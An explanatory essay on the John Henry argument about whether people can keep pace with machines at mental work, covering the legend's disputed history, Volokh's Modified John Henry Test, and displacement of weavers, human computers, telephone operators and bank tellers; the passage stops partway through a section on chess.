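# The John Henry Argument: Can People Keep Pace with Machines That Become Cheaper and Faster at Mental Work?

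## What is the John Henry argument?

The John Henry argument holds that machines will take over one paid task after another, because they become cheaper and better every year while people hardly change. It is named after an American folk hero, a Black railway worker who beat a steam drill in a race and died of the effort. His work was physical, but writers now use his story mostly to talk about mental work, such as translation, programming, legal drafting and most kinds of office work. In Route Fifty's *I stopped being John Henry* (2026), the John Henry figure is a programme manager. An AI agent (a system that carries out a task of many steps with little or no human help) drafts in 20 minutes a proposal that used to take three days, and the manager quietly decides that the machine's version falls a little short.

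A task is one piece of work with a definable output, such as drilling a hole or translating a page. A job is a bundle of tasks. Displacement happens when a machine takes over a task that an employer used to pay people to do, whether or not those people find other work. A large part of the cost of doing a task with an AI system is compute, the computing capacity the system uses, which companies measure in operations or rent by the hour.

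### The legend

John Henry was a steel driver. According to *John Henry*, an exhibit in e-WV, the online West Virginia Encyclopedia, a driver swung a long-handled hammer at a steel drill to sink a hole into the rock. His partner, the shaker or turner, held the drill and turned it after every blow. When the hole was deep enough, the crew packed it with explosives, blasted the rock loose and started again. Progress was slow. At the Lewis Tunnel in Virginia, six of these two-man teams worked twelve-hour shifts to make enough holes for one blast, which moved the tunnel forward by ten feet (Maxwell, 2017).

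In the ballad, the railway brings a steam drill to the tunnel, and John Henry swears that he will die with his hammer in his hand before he lets it beat him. They drill side by side, and he makes fifteen feet (fourteen in many versions) to the drill's nine. Then he collapses and dies. The historian Scott Reynolds Nelson, in the opening of *Steel Drivin' Man* (2006), counts almost two hundred recorded versions of the song. Most of them end at his grave. The argument gets its force from what happened later, when better drills reached the tunnels and the trade of steel driving disappeared.

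### What the record supports

Nobody has settled whether the race took place, or where. In *On the Trail of John Henry*, the sociologist Guy B. Johnson (1929) collected accounts that differ on how John Henry died (under his partner's hammer, under a train, or ill in bed) and on his surname (Dabney, Dula, Martin, Jones, Brown or Whitsett). Most of Johnson's informants agreed that John Henry drove steel drills into rock, beat a steam drill and died in a railway tunnel.

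In June 1927 Johnson spent four days at Talcott, West Virginia, beside the Big Bend Tunnel of the Chesapeake & Ohio Railway (C&O), where most singers set the story. There he met Neal Miller, who said he had started at the tunnel in 1869, aged seventeen, carrying water and drills for the steel drivers. As Miller remembered it, the drill company's agent brought the machine, John Henry wanted to drive against it, and the test lasted all day and part of the next. Miller said that John Henry won and did not drop dead, but fell ill with a fever and died soon afterwards. Two years earlier Miller had told Louis Chappell, Johnson's rival in the search, that other workers said John Henry was killed later in the tunnel. Appalachian History's *John Henry was hammering* (2017) prints both statements. Miller was speaking more than fifty years after the event, and because his accounts of the death differ,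 he is a better witness to the contest than to the death.

The railway disputed even the contest. Its chief engineer, C. W. Johns, told Johnson that nobody had ever used a steam drill at Big Bend, but he also said that a fire had destroyed the papers from the period, so he had no records to support his denial. In *John Henry*, Satterfield (1984) claims that C&O records show a steam drill at Big Bend early in 1872, but he quotes no document. Nelson later found tunnelling records that the company had believed lost, and he found no steam drill at Big Bend in them.

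Nelson did find steam drills at the Lewis Tunnel, about forty miles away. His search began with a verse in which they take John Henry to "the white house" and bury him in the sand while locomotives roar by. In William & Mary's *Q&A with Nelson*, he recalls seeing a white building, sand and a railway line in a picture of the old Virginia penitentiary. The prison's records held a John William Henry. According to William & Mary's *Finding John Henry*, he was nineteen when he entered the prison in November 1866, on a ten-year sentence for housebreaking and larceny, and he stood barely five feet tall. The railway could not get free men to do the harsh work of tunnelling through the mountains, so it leased prisoners at 25 cents a day. Most of them died. Nelson attributes the deaths to silicosis, a lung disease caused by breathing rock dust, which crews raised by blasting and drilling very hard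 rock without wetting it down. On this account, the state sent John Henry to the tunnel, he challenged nobody, and the dust probably killed him.

John Garst, who has spent years researching the legend, disputes nearly all of this in History News Network's *On the Trail of the Real John Henry*. He objects that no document shows this prisoner driving steel or anyone at the Lewis Tunnel racing a drill, and that no version of the ballad names that tunnel. His own candidate is a former slave called John Henry Dabney, who supposedly raced a salesman's drill beside a tunnel in Alabama on 20 September 1887. Nelson replies that two contemporary sources describe men and steam drills working side by side at the Lewis Tunnel, while Garst has only testimony and no evidence that anyone used steam drills at the Alabama site. Nelson has the better documents, but they show only the tunnel, the machines and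 a prisoner of the right name, not a race. Staff at the Library of Virginia leave open whether Nelson has the right man, and the National Park Service's *John Henry and the Coming of the Railroad* still sets the contest at Big Bend, though it calls death from exhaustion unlikely.

For the argument about machines, his identity matters much less than the quality of the drill, and on that the record is more useful than the song. In BackStory's *Died With A Hammer In His Hand*, Nelson says that construction reports from 1871 describe the drills failing. They were bulky and slow, and he thinks that any two ordinary people could have beaten one. A human shaker rocked and twisted the steel so that it bit into the rock and shed the debris, while the early machines jammed. By 1880, he says, no human could win. Satterfield gives one of the reasons, taken from an engineering treatise of 1878: the first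 drills had a straight bit that suited Big Bend's shale badly, and a year or two later engineers learned that a cross-shaped or Z-shaped bit did better in such rock. So the famous victory needed no hero, and it had a shelf life of less than a decade. (If Garst is right about 1887, Nelson's date is too early for at least some drills. The direction of change would be the same.)

### Volokh's principle

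People have drawn different lessons from the story. The men who sang it at work took it as a warning against working too fast. Nelson explains that they sang the hammer songs slowly to hold the pace down, because working too hard would kill a man. The programmer Sean Goedecke, in *John Henry and the large language model*, sees the story as a fable about pride, and he thinks of it when he reads programmers who look down on a colleague for his views on AI. Scottish Left Review's *Large Language Steam Engines* starts from Nelson's history and compares the early drill with language models, the AI systems that produce text. It argues that both turn out more work of lower quality, and that the real John Henry probably died from having to work around the machine's faults.

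*The John Henry principle*, a 2017 post of a few lines on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, states the lesson about jobs most clearly. Its author, Eugene Volokh, then a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote that John Henry may beat the drill by fifteen feet to nine, but "Steam Drill 2.0 is always on the way", and there will be no improved John Henry. A contest compares the two on one day, but an employer deciding how to dig next year's tunnels cares how fast each is improving, and engineers are improving only the drill.

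### The Modified John Henry Test

Two years later, Volokh's *Chief Justice Robots* (2019) turned the legend into a procedure for deciding when a machine is good enough for a skilled task. He needed one for his thought experiment about whether a computer program could ever serve as a judge. He starts by evaluating the machine on whether its output gives people what they need, regardless of whether it reasons as people do.

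In the test, organisers pick about ten average performers in a field, such as working translators, and add the computer program as another contestant. Every contestant does the same ten or so tasks, such as translating passages. If the results can't be measured objectively, a panel of about ten experts grades them without knowing which contestant is the machine. If the program does at least as well as the average human contestant, it passes, and Volokh would call it an adequate substitute for people in that field. The panel need not be unanimous, though a cautious organiser could require a large majority.

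Volokh's test replaces the machine's opponent in the legend, the best steel driver alive, with what he calls the ordinary schlub, an unremarkable person doing the job for a living. In his view, John Henry's win proved that a team of John Henrys would beat a team of steam drills, but the railway could not hire such a team because there was only one John Henry.

One exceptional worker adds little to a railway's total output, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a railway employs a hundred hand-drilling teams, and that an ordinary team drills eight feet in the time that the steam drill takes to drill nine and John Henry takes to drill fifteen. A hundred ordinary teams drill 800 feet in that time. With John Henry on one of the teams, the total rises to 807, but a hundred steam drills would drill 900. The railway would therefore gain 93 feet by replacing everyone, including John Henry, even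 though he beats the machine by six feet.

The railway cared about cost as well as speed. Volokh corrects himself in the same passage to say that the drill had to be more cost-effective than the average team, and he quotes a 2004 song by the band Drive-By Truckers in which the new machine was "cheap as hell and only John would work as well." The railway therefore had to compare cost per foot of hole, which depends as much on what the workers cost as on what the machine can do. Free labourers on the C&O earned a little under a dollar a day, by e-WV's account, and leased prisoners cost 25 cents. At eight feet a day, a two-man team of free men would have cost the railway about 25 cents a foot and a team of prisoners about 6 cents. A steam drill that cost 15 cents a foot to run would have replaced the free men but not the prisoners.

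Volokh adds two refinements. The machine should be compared with the average of the people an employer would otherwise hire, so a company with billions at stake in a deal should compare the software with the first-rate translators it normally pays for. And a machine that does somewhat worse than people may still be the sensible choice if it is much cheaper. The test measures only quality, not price, and an average over ten tasks can hide a rare, expensive mistake. A very similar blind comparison has already been done for law teaching. Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, found that contracts professors preferred AI answers to their colleagues' about 75% of the time, although the best professor matched the AI.

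### The argument in numbered steps

Put together, the legend and Volokh's reading of it give this argument:

1. Investment makes machines cheaper and better at a task, year after year.
2. The speed and cost of people doing the same task change slowly.
3. Employers buy the cheapest work that is good enough.
4. So, sooner or later, employers give the task to machines, and people lose it.

The steam drill fits the claim about investment well, and Volokh expects the same of translation software and self-driving cars. An example shows why the gap between the two rates of change matters so much. Suppose a machine costs a hundred times as much as a person for the same output, and its cost halves each year. It becomes cheaper than the person after about 6.6 years, because 2 to the power of 6.6 is roughly 100. If people also improve, so that the cost of their output falls by 2% a year, which would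 be fast for most trades, the machine becomes cheaper after about 6.8 years, a delay of about ten weeks.

The same arithmetic shows where the reasoning could fail. If the machine's cost stopped falling at twice the human cost, the machine would never become cheaper than a person, however fast its early progress had been. The reasoning would also fail if the machine's quality leveled off below what employers will accept. Anyone making the argument therefore has to show, for each task, that the improvement will last long enough.

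People's cost is also less fixed than the second step suggests. A steel driver can't double his speed, but he can accept lower pay. A worker who does so can keep a task for some time after the machine has caught up, though the task is then worth less to him.

The claim about employers depends on what counts as "good enough". For the C&O, a blast hole was good enough if it was deep enough for the charge, no matter how it was drilled. Other buyers do care who does the work, and sometimes the law restricts who may do it. Volokh himself thinks that AI judges would probably require changes to the federal and state constitutions, however good their opinions were. The price of a machine also has to include the cost of its failures. A drill that jams needs a crew standing by to free it, and the crew's wages are part of the drill's cost per foot.

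### From losing the task to losing a livelihood

Even if every step holds, the conclusion covers one task. Many people who cite John Henry have a bigger one in mind, that workers will end up without a decent income. To get there the argument needs two more lines:

5. No other well-paid task is left for the people who lost this one.
6. So they lose their livelihood.

A steel driver who lost his task to a machine was close to losing his job, because the job was nearly all one task. A programme manager's job contains dozens of tasks, and a machine that drafts proposals leaves her with the meetings, the budget and the awkward phone calls. Whether she is better or worse off depends on how the machine affects the rest of her work. Economists call a machine a substitute when it does the work in a person's place, and a complement when it makes the person's own work worth more.

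The same machine can replace some workers and help others, depending on their jobs. Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker?* (2026) contrasts telephone switchboard operators, whom new technology replaced outright, with the blogger himself, who could check many more cited articles once the internet let him look them up from his desk instead of walking to the library stacks. The post discusses a paper by the economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson, who call technologies pro-worker if they "make human skills and expertise more valuable". With such technologies, the argument would fail at its fifth line, because a better-paid task would remain after the machine took over the old one.

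The argument could also fail if people can find work elsewhere in the economy. Employers might keep paying people even for tasks that machines do better, because of what economists call comparative advantage, the gain from leaving each task to whoever gives up least to do it. The legend is a poor guide to AI here, because a steam drill could only drill, and a man who lost his job to it could look for work in the many trades where it was no use. An AI system that improves at translation tends to improve at programming and bookkeeping in the same year. That makes it harder to assume that other well-paid tasks will remain, which is why people who accept the first four lines of the argument disagree mostly about the fifth.

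### Three meanings of keeping pace

Much of the argument over whether people can keep pace with machines is about what keeping pace means. It may mean winning a contest, where someone, usually a champion, still does the task better or faster than the machine. It may mean that an employer who knows both prices would still hire the person for the task. Or it may mean earning a good living, whether at that task or at something else.

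Each of these can be true without the others. John Henry won his contest, but Volokh considers the win practically pointless because it didn't show how the crews the railway could actually hire would perform. A worker can lose every race and still be worth hiring if his wages are low enough. A steel driver who left the trade in 1880 for steady, well-paid work in another would have lost to the drill on the first two counts and still made a good living.

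These meanings also call for different evidence. A chess match or programming competition bears on the first meaning and very little on the rest. Volokh's test, together with a price list, bears on whether an ordinary worker is worth hiring. Only wages and employment records can show whether people still earn a good living. The Lewis Tunnel shows why evidence for one meaning shouldn't be taken as proof of another. Most of the prisoners who drilled there were dead within five or six years, even though, if Nelson is right, they out-drilled the machines beside them and the railway had every reason to keep using them at 25 cents a day.

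## What happened to earlier workers whom machines outpaced?

Most people who reject the John Henry argument appeal to history. Machines have been taking over tasks for more than two centuries, yet most adults in rich countries still work for pay. They infer that displaced workers usually find other work. If so, the argument's fifth line, that no other well-paid task is left for these workers, is usually false.

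This section covers five trades in which a machine overtook people at the task that defined their work. The results often differed between incumbents, who were already in the trade when the machine arrived, and later entrants, the younger people who might have joined it.

### Rock drillers

The steam drill replaced both the hammer and the worker's muscle, but for some years it was a poor replacement. The jamming that Nelson found in the Lewis Tunnel reports was common elsewhere. At the Hoosac Tunnel in Massachusetts, the drills installed in the summer of 1866 broke down so often that the engineers gave up on them within months and turned to a sturdier compressed-air model designed by Charles Burleigh.

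A contractor cared about a drill's average speed over the whole shift, including the time it was stopped. A drill that cuts three feet an hour but runs for only a third of the shift averages one foot an hour, so two men who cut a foot and a half an hour without stopping will beat it. Drills caught up with hand drillers by about 1880, largely because mechanics made them break down less often.

A machine drill needed a boiler or compressor, piping and a mechanic. Builders of a long railway tunnel could spread that expense over thousands of feet of hole, but small mines could not, so hand drilling survived in the mines of the American West into the twentieth century, a generation after it had disappeared from the big tunnels.

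The machines also made the dust worse because they ground up rock much faster than a hammer did. Miners called the dry drills widow-makers. In the late 1890s J. George Leyner, an inventor in Denver, introduced a drill that forced water through a hollow steel to keep the dust down, but many employers continued to drill without water. At Hawks Nest in West Virginia, contractors used machine drills to drive a tunnel through almost pure silica in 1930 and 1931. Silicosis, which Nelson thinks also killed John Henry, killed several hundred of their workers, most of them Black migrants.

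Historians know little about where individual steel drivers went, but more about what happened to their jobs. An early machine drill needed a runner and a helper, as many men as a hammer team, but it drilled much farther, so each foot took less labour. Manufacturers then brought out a lighter drill that one man could handle, which eliminated the helper's job. The one-man drill was a main grievance in the upper Michigan copper strike of 1913–14, which the miners lost. Even so, demand for coal, ore and tunnels grew so much that American mining employed several times as many people in 1910 as in 1870. Young men could still find work underground, though they would be running machines.

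### Handloom weavers

A weaver passes a shuttle carrying thread through the lengthwise threads stretched on a loom. Each pass is called a pick. People did this by hand until the early nineteenth century, mostly at home, for merchants who supplied the yarn and paid by the piece. The power loom threw the shuttle mechanically, in a factory with a steam engine.

Hand weavers had prospered because of an earlier machine. In *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (2016), the economic historian Robert Allen describes how the spinning factories of the 1780s produced cheap yarn that people had to weave by hand because there was no working machine for weaving. By 1810–20 Britain had close to a quarter of a million hand weavers, and in the best years they earned two or three times a labourer's pay. The spinning machine created work for weavers but replaced the women who had spun at home, often in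 the weavers' own households. Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* describes many of these spinners moving into weaving. In Allen's bleaker account, women stopped earning and families had to live on the man's wage alone.

The first power looms were slow. Edmund Cartwright spent about £30,000 on them from the 1780s without making one profitable. William Horrocks patented the first commercially successful design in 1803, and his loom averaged 35 picks (passes of the shuttle) a minute. Allen estimates that a good hand weaver made 100 picks a minute while the shuttle was moving, or about 65 averaged over the working day, since setting up and mending threads took a third of the time.

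It paid because of everything around it. Factory owners could run a loom for 12 to 14 hours a day, and they hired women, who cost less than the male weavers. A machine for stiffening the yarn beforehand let one weaver, with an assistant, mind two looms. On Allen's figures, two looms at 35 picks a minute over 13 hours make about 55,000 picks. A hand weaver at 65 picks over nine and a half hours makes about 37,000. The factory weaver's lead was therefore about half as much again at the start, and by 1836, with looms averaging 100 picks, it was more than fourfold. (Knowable Magazine's figure, that one power loom could outproduce 10 to 20 hand weavers, is hard to square with these speeds. Even the looms of 1860 made only about three times as many picks a minute as a hand weaver.)

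Allen also argues that the weavers' high pay led manufacturers to adopt the power loom. He calculated the return on a mill of 100 power looms at the prices of 1800–14, when investors wanted 10 to 15% a year. At the weavers' actual wages, a loom averaging 38 picks a minute returned 15%. Had they earned only a building labourer's wage, cloth would have been cheaper, and a loom would have needed about 64 picks a minute to be worth installing, a speed that engineers reached only around 1820. Allen checks his argument against Ulster, where linen weavers earned about a shilling a day. Power looms needed only small changes to weave linen, yet Ulster still wove by hand in the 1840s. Manufacturers there switched in the 1850s, after famine and emigration had made labour scarce and wages had risen.

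Hand weavers' pay in the English cotton trade fell from about 240 pence a week in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820, according to Knowable Magazine, while factory workers earned around 120 pence throughout. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson (2024) estimate that weavers' real wages fell by more than half over the same period, and they attribute the fall partly to the weavers' lack of other options. By the middle of the century, a building labourer earned three to four times as much as a hand weaver, according to Allen's figures.

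The power loom can't have caused all of that early fall in pay. Britain had only about 14,000 power looms in 1820, few compared with its hand weavers. The boom had drawn large numbers of people into a trade that was easy to learn, and when the wars with France ended, soldiers came home looking for work. The power loom had its larger effect afterwards, by keeping pay from recovering. Weavers responded by working for less. Their numbers held up until the 1830s, and some 40,000 were still weaving by hand in 1850, almost half a century after Horrocks's patent, though the work no longer gave them a living.

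Some workers fought back. The Luddites, named after a mythical leader, Ned Ludd, began breaking knitting frames in Nottinghamshire in 1811, chiefly in protest at employers who used them to make shoddy goods at low rates. In 1812 the movement spread to Lancashire, where crowds attacked power-loom mills. Parliament made machine-breaking a hanging offence, and in January 1813 the authorities at York hanged seventeen men. Resistance sometimes kept machines out of an area. *The Industrial Revolution*, an economic history, records that silk weavers in eastern England were apparently so hostile to machinery that nobody tried to introduce it there. Manufacturers in Manchester and Macclesfield then undersold the weavers completely.

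Later entrants went into the mills, where they did poorly as well, and factory wages barely rose until the late 1830s. The economist James Bessen, in *Toil and Technology* (2015), thinks pay stagnated until employers had standardised the skills of mill work. He finds that weavers' wages rose sharply compared with other workers' late in the century, by which time the hand weavers of 1806 had died. A footnote in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024), a version of Acemoglu and Johnson's paper, quotes the judgement that during the Industrial Revolution the wait lasted, "by many estimates", longer than an average working lifetime.

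### Human computers

Until the 1940s, a computer was a person who calculated for a living. David Alan Grier's *When Computers Were Human* (2005) covers the history of this trade from eighteenth-century astronomy to the Second World War. Its largest American office was the Mathematical Tables Project, which a government relief agency opened in New York in 1938. The project employed up to 450 people, many with little schooling. The mathematicians in charge split each calculation into steps so simple that one group of workers did nothing but add.

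Electronic machines took over the arithmetic itself. The University of Pennsylvania built the computer ENIAC for the US Army and unveiled it in 1946. Its standard job was to calculate the path of an artillery shell. This took a trained person with a desk calculator about 20 hours and ENIAC about 30 seconds, so ENIAC was 2,400 times as fast. It cost nearly $500,000, roughly 300 years' salary for one of the women who had been doing the work at about $1,600 a year. But at that speed, ENIAC could do 300 years of full-time work, some 600,000 hours, in 250 hours.

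That calculation leaves out the time ENIAC stood idle. Its vacuum tubes failed often, and its operators had to reset switches and cables by hand for each new kind of problem, which could take days. It suited the army, which needed thousands of nearly identical shell paths. An office with a single awkward calculation was better off keeping its human computers, so displacement took about twenty years. Langley, the American aeronautics laboratory in Virginia, started hiring women as computers in 1935 and still had some in the late 1950s. The mathematician Katherine Johnson had started there as a computer. Before John Glenn orbited the Earth in 1962, he asked for her to check the electronic computer's figures by hand, which took her a day and a half.

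Many of the displaced workers found work unusually similar to their old jobs. The army chose ENIAC's first six programmers from its own human computers because they knew the calculations. At Langley, Dorothy Vaughan, who had run a section of Black women computers, learned the programming language Fortran and taught it to her colleagues. Veterans of the Tables Project edited a handbook of mathematical functions that engineers used for decades after 1964. Young people who were good at figures could go into programming, which eventually employed far more people than hand computing had.

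These encouraging stories come from the offices and memoirs of people who kept working with the machines. The clerks who added columns for the Tables Project left far fewer records, and nobody can say what share of them found work as good.

### Telephone operators

The evidence is much better for telephone operators, because researchers can compare towns that mechanised with similar towns that had not. In a manual exchange, an operator connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. With mechanical switching, each turn of the caller's dial sent electrical pulses that moved switches at the exchange to connect the call. This replaced operators entirely in local calling, but they still handled long-distance calls, information and emergencies.

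Inventors had a working automatic exchange by the early 1890s, but AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, kept using operators for another quarter of a century. Its trials of automatic exchanges from 1902 showed no advantage in cost or performance. Automation became more worthwhile as cities grew. In an exchange with *N* subscribers, one more subscriber adds *N* possible connections, so operators in big cities had more positions to learn and more calls needed several operators. In 1917 AT&T's engineers began recommending dial service for large cities, where they expected it to cut the number of operators by up to 80%.

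Even so, AT&T did not finish automating call switching until 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2023) attributes the delay to how closely call switching was tied to almost every other part of the business, so that replacing operators meant changing much else at the same time. Subscribers needed new telephones, numbers and directories. In any one town, though, engineers made the final change in minutes by cutting the wires to the old switchboard and connecting the new equipment.

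Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) used this patchwork as a natural experiment in *Answering the Call of Automation*. They dated the changeovers from AT&T's archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages, and focused on 2,846 places with at most 100,000 people, 261 of which had switched to dial by 1940. The timing depended a good deal on local managers' decisions. For example, Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, but Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, didn't switch until 1939.

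To follow the incumbents, they had to find the same women in two successive censuses, which is hard because most women changed their names when they married. They used family trees that descendants and genealogists had posted online, and linked about 27,000 operators to their records ten years later. They then matched operators with working women of similar age and background in the same neighbourhood, and estimated:

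effect = (operators − neighbours, in towns that switched) − (operators − neighbours, in towns that did not)

The subtraction removes changes that affected all working women in a town and changes that affected operators everywhere. In towns that kept manual exchanges, operators were about 24 percentage points more likely than their neighbours to be operators ten years later. In towns that switched, the gap was about 8 points smaller. The switch also made operators over 25 about 7 points less likely to have any job. Among women still working, about one in ten ended up in a lower-paid occupation because of the switch, and the typical pay of their occupations was about 5% lower than it would otherwise have been. Turnover ran as high as 40% a year, so many operators would have left anyway, and the harm fell mostly on women who had treated the work as a career.

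A government survey of the time, which Feigenbaum and Gross cite, traced 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year later, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had jobs elsewhere, in shops, offices and factories and on other firms' switchboards. The other 27 were in neither group, and many of those who found work had first been unemployed and then accepted lower pay.

To study later entrants, Feigenbaum and Gross compared women aged 16 to 25 in each census from 1910 to 1940, before and after their towns switched to dial telephones. The number of young operators immediately fell by 50 to 80%. The share of young women in work rose by an estimated 0.03 percentage points, but the margin of error is more than 0.8 points either way, and the lost operator jobs amounted to only 0.66 points. This estimate alone therefore can't quite rule out that nothing replaced the lost jobs.

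The pattern of job growth makes that unlikely. Secretarial and restaurant work grew in the towns that switched, by far more than if the would-be operators had spread across all occupations in the usual proportions. Most of the extra secretarial jobs were in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that doctors and lawyers who wanted a stenographer had been competing with the telephone company for the same young women. Women of 21 to 25 tended to move into office jobs that paid about as well, while more of the teenagers went into waitressing, which paid less. Wages in these occupations did not clearly fall, though the wage data are too rough to rule out a change of 10% in either direction.

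### Bank tellers

ATMs reached American banks in the 1970s and took over tellers' most common tasks, handing out cash and accepting deposits. Bessen reports that between 1988 and 2004 the average urban branch went from 20 tellers to 13. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks competed by opening more of them, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%. The remaining tellers spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and services to customers they knew.

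Economists have retold this story so often that the essayist David Oks calls it "a minor parable of the economics profession". But the average urban branch went from 20 tellers to 13 while the number of urban branches rose by 43%, so the total number of tellers in urban branches fell by about 7%. Bessen claims only that teller jobs did not disappear, which is true. Deregulation, as well as the ATM, encouraged banks to open branches, according to a passage from the economist David Autor in Marcellus' *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs but the iPhone did*, an investment firm's digest of Oks's essay.

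The parable also ends too early. Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, dates the real disruption to about 2010, when customers began to bank on their phones. Phones removed the reason to visit a branch, whereas ATMs had replaced only part of what happened at the counter. The share of customers who called a branch their main way of banking fell from 36% in 2007 to 9% by 2025. This shift also required a change in the law, which Congress made in 2000 when it gave electronic signatures the same validity as ink ones.

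Estimates of the fall in teller jobs since 2010 differ. Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports a little over 340,000 remaining tellers, nearly 30% fewer than in 2010, which implies about 490,000 then. The Ford School's *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)* gives a 2010 figure of about 600,000, which would make the drop over 40%. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects another 44,700 jobs, or 13%, to disappear between 2025 and 2035.

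Even so, most tellers need not lose a job. The bureau expects about 26,800 openings a year while employment shrinks by about 4,500 a year, so about 31,000 tellers must leave annually. Banks could make the whole cut by leaving one vacancy in seven unfilled. Those who lose out are mostly people trying to enter the occupation later. The Burning Glass Institute found that job advertisements for tellers have fallen by almost two-thirds. Teller jobs were a common way into banking for people without a degree. Schickling argues that mobile banking also created jobs for security analysts, product managers and payment engineers, but he gives no evidence that former tellers got them.

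### What decided the outcomes

Whether a trade kept its workers depended partly on how much more people bought when the price fell. The number of workers a trade needs is its output multiplied by the labour in each unit. If a machine cuts that labour to a fraction *a*, output must rise to 1/*a* times its old level for employment to hold. When banks cut tellers per branch from 20 to 13, the number of branches had to rise to 1.54 times its old level, and it rose to 1.43 times. Bessen calculates that nineteenth-century power looms removed 98% of the labour in a yard of cloth, so output had to grow fiftyfold. He points out that factory weaving jobs still increased, because cheap cloth sold in such quantities. But his count leaves out the hand weavers, who were losing their living.

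Automation can't create work through lower prices if the seller keeps the saving. AT&T usually raised its rates when a town switched to dial, and Feigenbaum and Gross calculate that dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone. So the new work for young women can't have come from cheaper calls.

Growing demand also doesn't help workers if machines do all of the extra work. Demand for arithmetic grew more after 1945 than demand in any of these other cases, but none of the extra work went to people with desk calculators. How workers fared depended on how much of the job the machine took. ATMs left tellers with questions, loans and difficult customers, and each new branch needed people to deal with them. Banking by phone left tellers much less to do. The power loom took over everything hand weavers sold, leaving only the job of minding machines, and mill owners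 preferred to hire other people for that at lower wages.

The displaced workers' other options mattered at least as much. A human computer who understood the calculation was useful to the people running the new machine. Would-be operators lived in towns where offices and restaurants were hiring. Feigenbaum and Gross find worse results where such employers were scarce. Employment held up less well in manufacturing towns, whose factories mostly hired men, and it fell after the switch in places where the Great Depression was most severe. Hand weavers had neither advantage, since their skill was no use to any other employer and their children could go into the mill more easily than they could.

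How fast jobs disappeared mattered chiefly in comparison with how fast workers ordinarily left. When people leave a trade quickly, as tellers do, employers can shrink it by hiring fewer beginners, but a decline of the same size in a trade where people stay for life displaces workers in mid-career. That fits the result for operators, among whom the older women who would have stayed suffered most.

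### Arguing from chosen cases

These five trades are not a random sample, so they can't show how often things turn out well. A writer can cite the tellers to reassure readers or the weavers to alarm them. The choice of end date matters as much. The tellers' history looks reassuring if it ends in 2004 and worrying if it ends in 2025, while the weavers' goes from worrying to reassuring between 1820 and 1890.

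David Ricardo, the most influential economist of his day, had watched spinning machines arrive while other work grew, and in 1819 he told the House of Commons that "machinery did not lessen the demand for labour". By then, hand weavers' pay had already collapsed. Two years later he added a chapter to his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* accepting that machines could leave workers redundant and worse off.

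Researchers can study telephone operators closely because the job was almost a single task, one company dominated the industry and newspapers printed the date of the switch to machines. Most jobs have none of these features, so choosing operators for their good data introduces a bias. Feigenbaum and Gross compare hundreds of towns, which guards against picking only towns where operators happened to do well, but it can't show that operators are typical of other workers. They were nearly all young white women (AT&T hired no Black operators until after 1940), and they probably had more alternatives than many other women of the time.

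Bessen looked at the major occupational groups in the three decades after personal computers arrived and found that the three that used computers most grew faster than the workforce as a whole. Only manufacturing shrank, by 5 million jobs, and growth elsewhere made up for the loss. These totals are better evidence than any one trade about whether work runs out, but they are poor evidence about whether displaced workers do well, since total employment can hold steady while a 50-year-old machinist stops working and a 22-year-old becomes a nurse.

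There is decent historical evidence that new work has appeared for later entrants, but much weaker evidence that existing workers come through unharmed. The history also supports the John Henry argument less than its proponents think. The argument's fourth line came true in all five trades, but its sixth, lost livelihoods, came true for a whole generation only among the weavers.

### The objection that this time is different

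Earlier machines mostly replaced muscle, or one narrow routine, and left the rest of mental work to people. If AI does not leave that work to people, workers' past success in moving to new jobs is a poor guide to the future, just as horses' long history of finding new work did not show what engines would do to them. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, says in Knowable Magazine that a general AI could perform "any cognitive task", which might leave few roles that only people can fill.

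Machines have competed with people's minds before. Human computers, telephone operators and bank tellers all did largely mental work. Calculating needed accuracy and sustained attention, and telephone companies screened applicants with aptitude tests and asked for quick arithmetic and a steady temper. Machines took over that work, far outpacing people at calculation, and no lasting unemployment followed among the young.

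But each machine did one kind of mental work. ENIAC could not decide which calculation was worth doing, and a dial exchange could not type a letter. Workers who moved took up other mental or social work that the machine couldn't do, such as programming, secretarial jobs, selling and advising customers. Those are among the tasks that companies now give to AI. In 2015 Bessen argued that computers made accurate medical predictions but lacked the bedside manner to guide a patient through a hard choice, and that computer scientists did not expect this to change soon. Eleven years later people discuss such choices with chatbots, so his forecast of machines' limits has held up less well than his history of the tellers.

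The scale differs as well. Mechanical switching removed about 2% of young women's jobs in the towns it reached, one town at a time, while other employers were growing. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimate that AI may affect as many as 40% of all jobs, Knowable Magazine reports. "Affect" covers help as well as replacement, so the two figures don't measure the same thing. There is a hint in the telephone study that a broader shock might reduce employment. Displaced young women found other work because other employers wanted them, but employment fell in the towns where the Depression had hit those employers hardest.

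## Can anyone still beat the machine in a contest?

Nobody can now beat the best programs at chess or, since the summer of 2026, at competitive programming. A person has beaten a top Go program in recent years, but only by using a trick that another program found. Contests give the clearest record of machines catching up with people at mental work, because both sides face the same problems under the same rules and the score decides the winner. However, contest results don't show whether anyone would pay the champion to do the work.

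### Chess

In February 1996 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, played six games in Philadelphia against Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. He lost the first game but won the match 4–2 (a win counts one point and a draw half). IBM's engineers then roughly doubled the machine's speed, to about 200 million positions a second, and brought in grandmasters to improve how it evaluated positions. In May 1997, in New York, the much stronger machine beat Kasparov 3½–2½, though he was about as strong as he had been fifteen months earlier.

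A single six-game match is weak evidence, especially as Kasparov lost the last game through an uncharacteristic opening mistake and IBM declined a rematch. For several years afterwards, top players could still draw matches with strong commercial programs. Vladimir Kramnik drew 4–4 with one in 2002, and Kasparov drew 3–3 with another in 2003. In 2006 Kramnik, by then world champion, lost 4–2 to Deep Fritz running on a desktop computer. Since then grandmasters have mostly played programs only when given a head start. Matches on equal terms came to seem futile about nine years after the first lost match.

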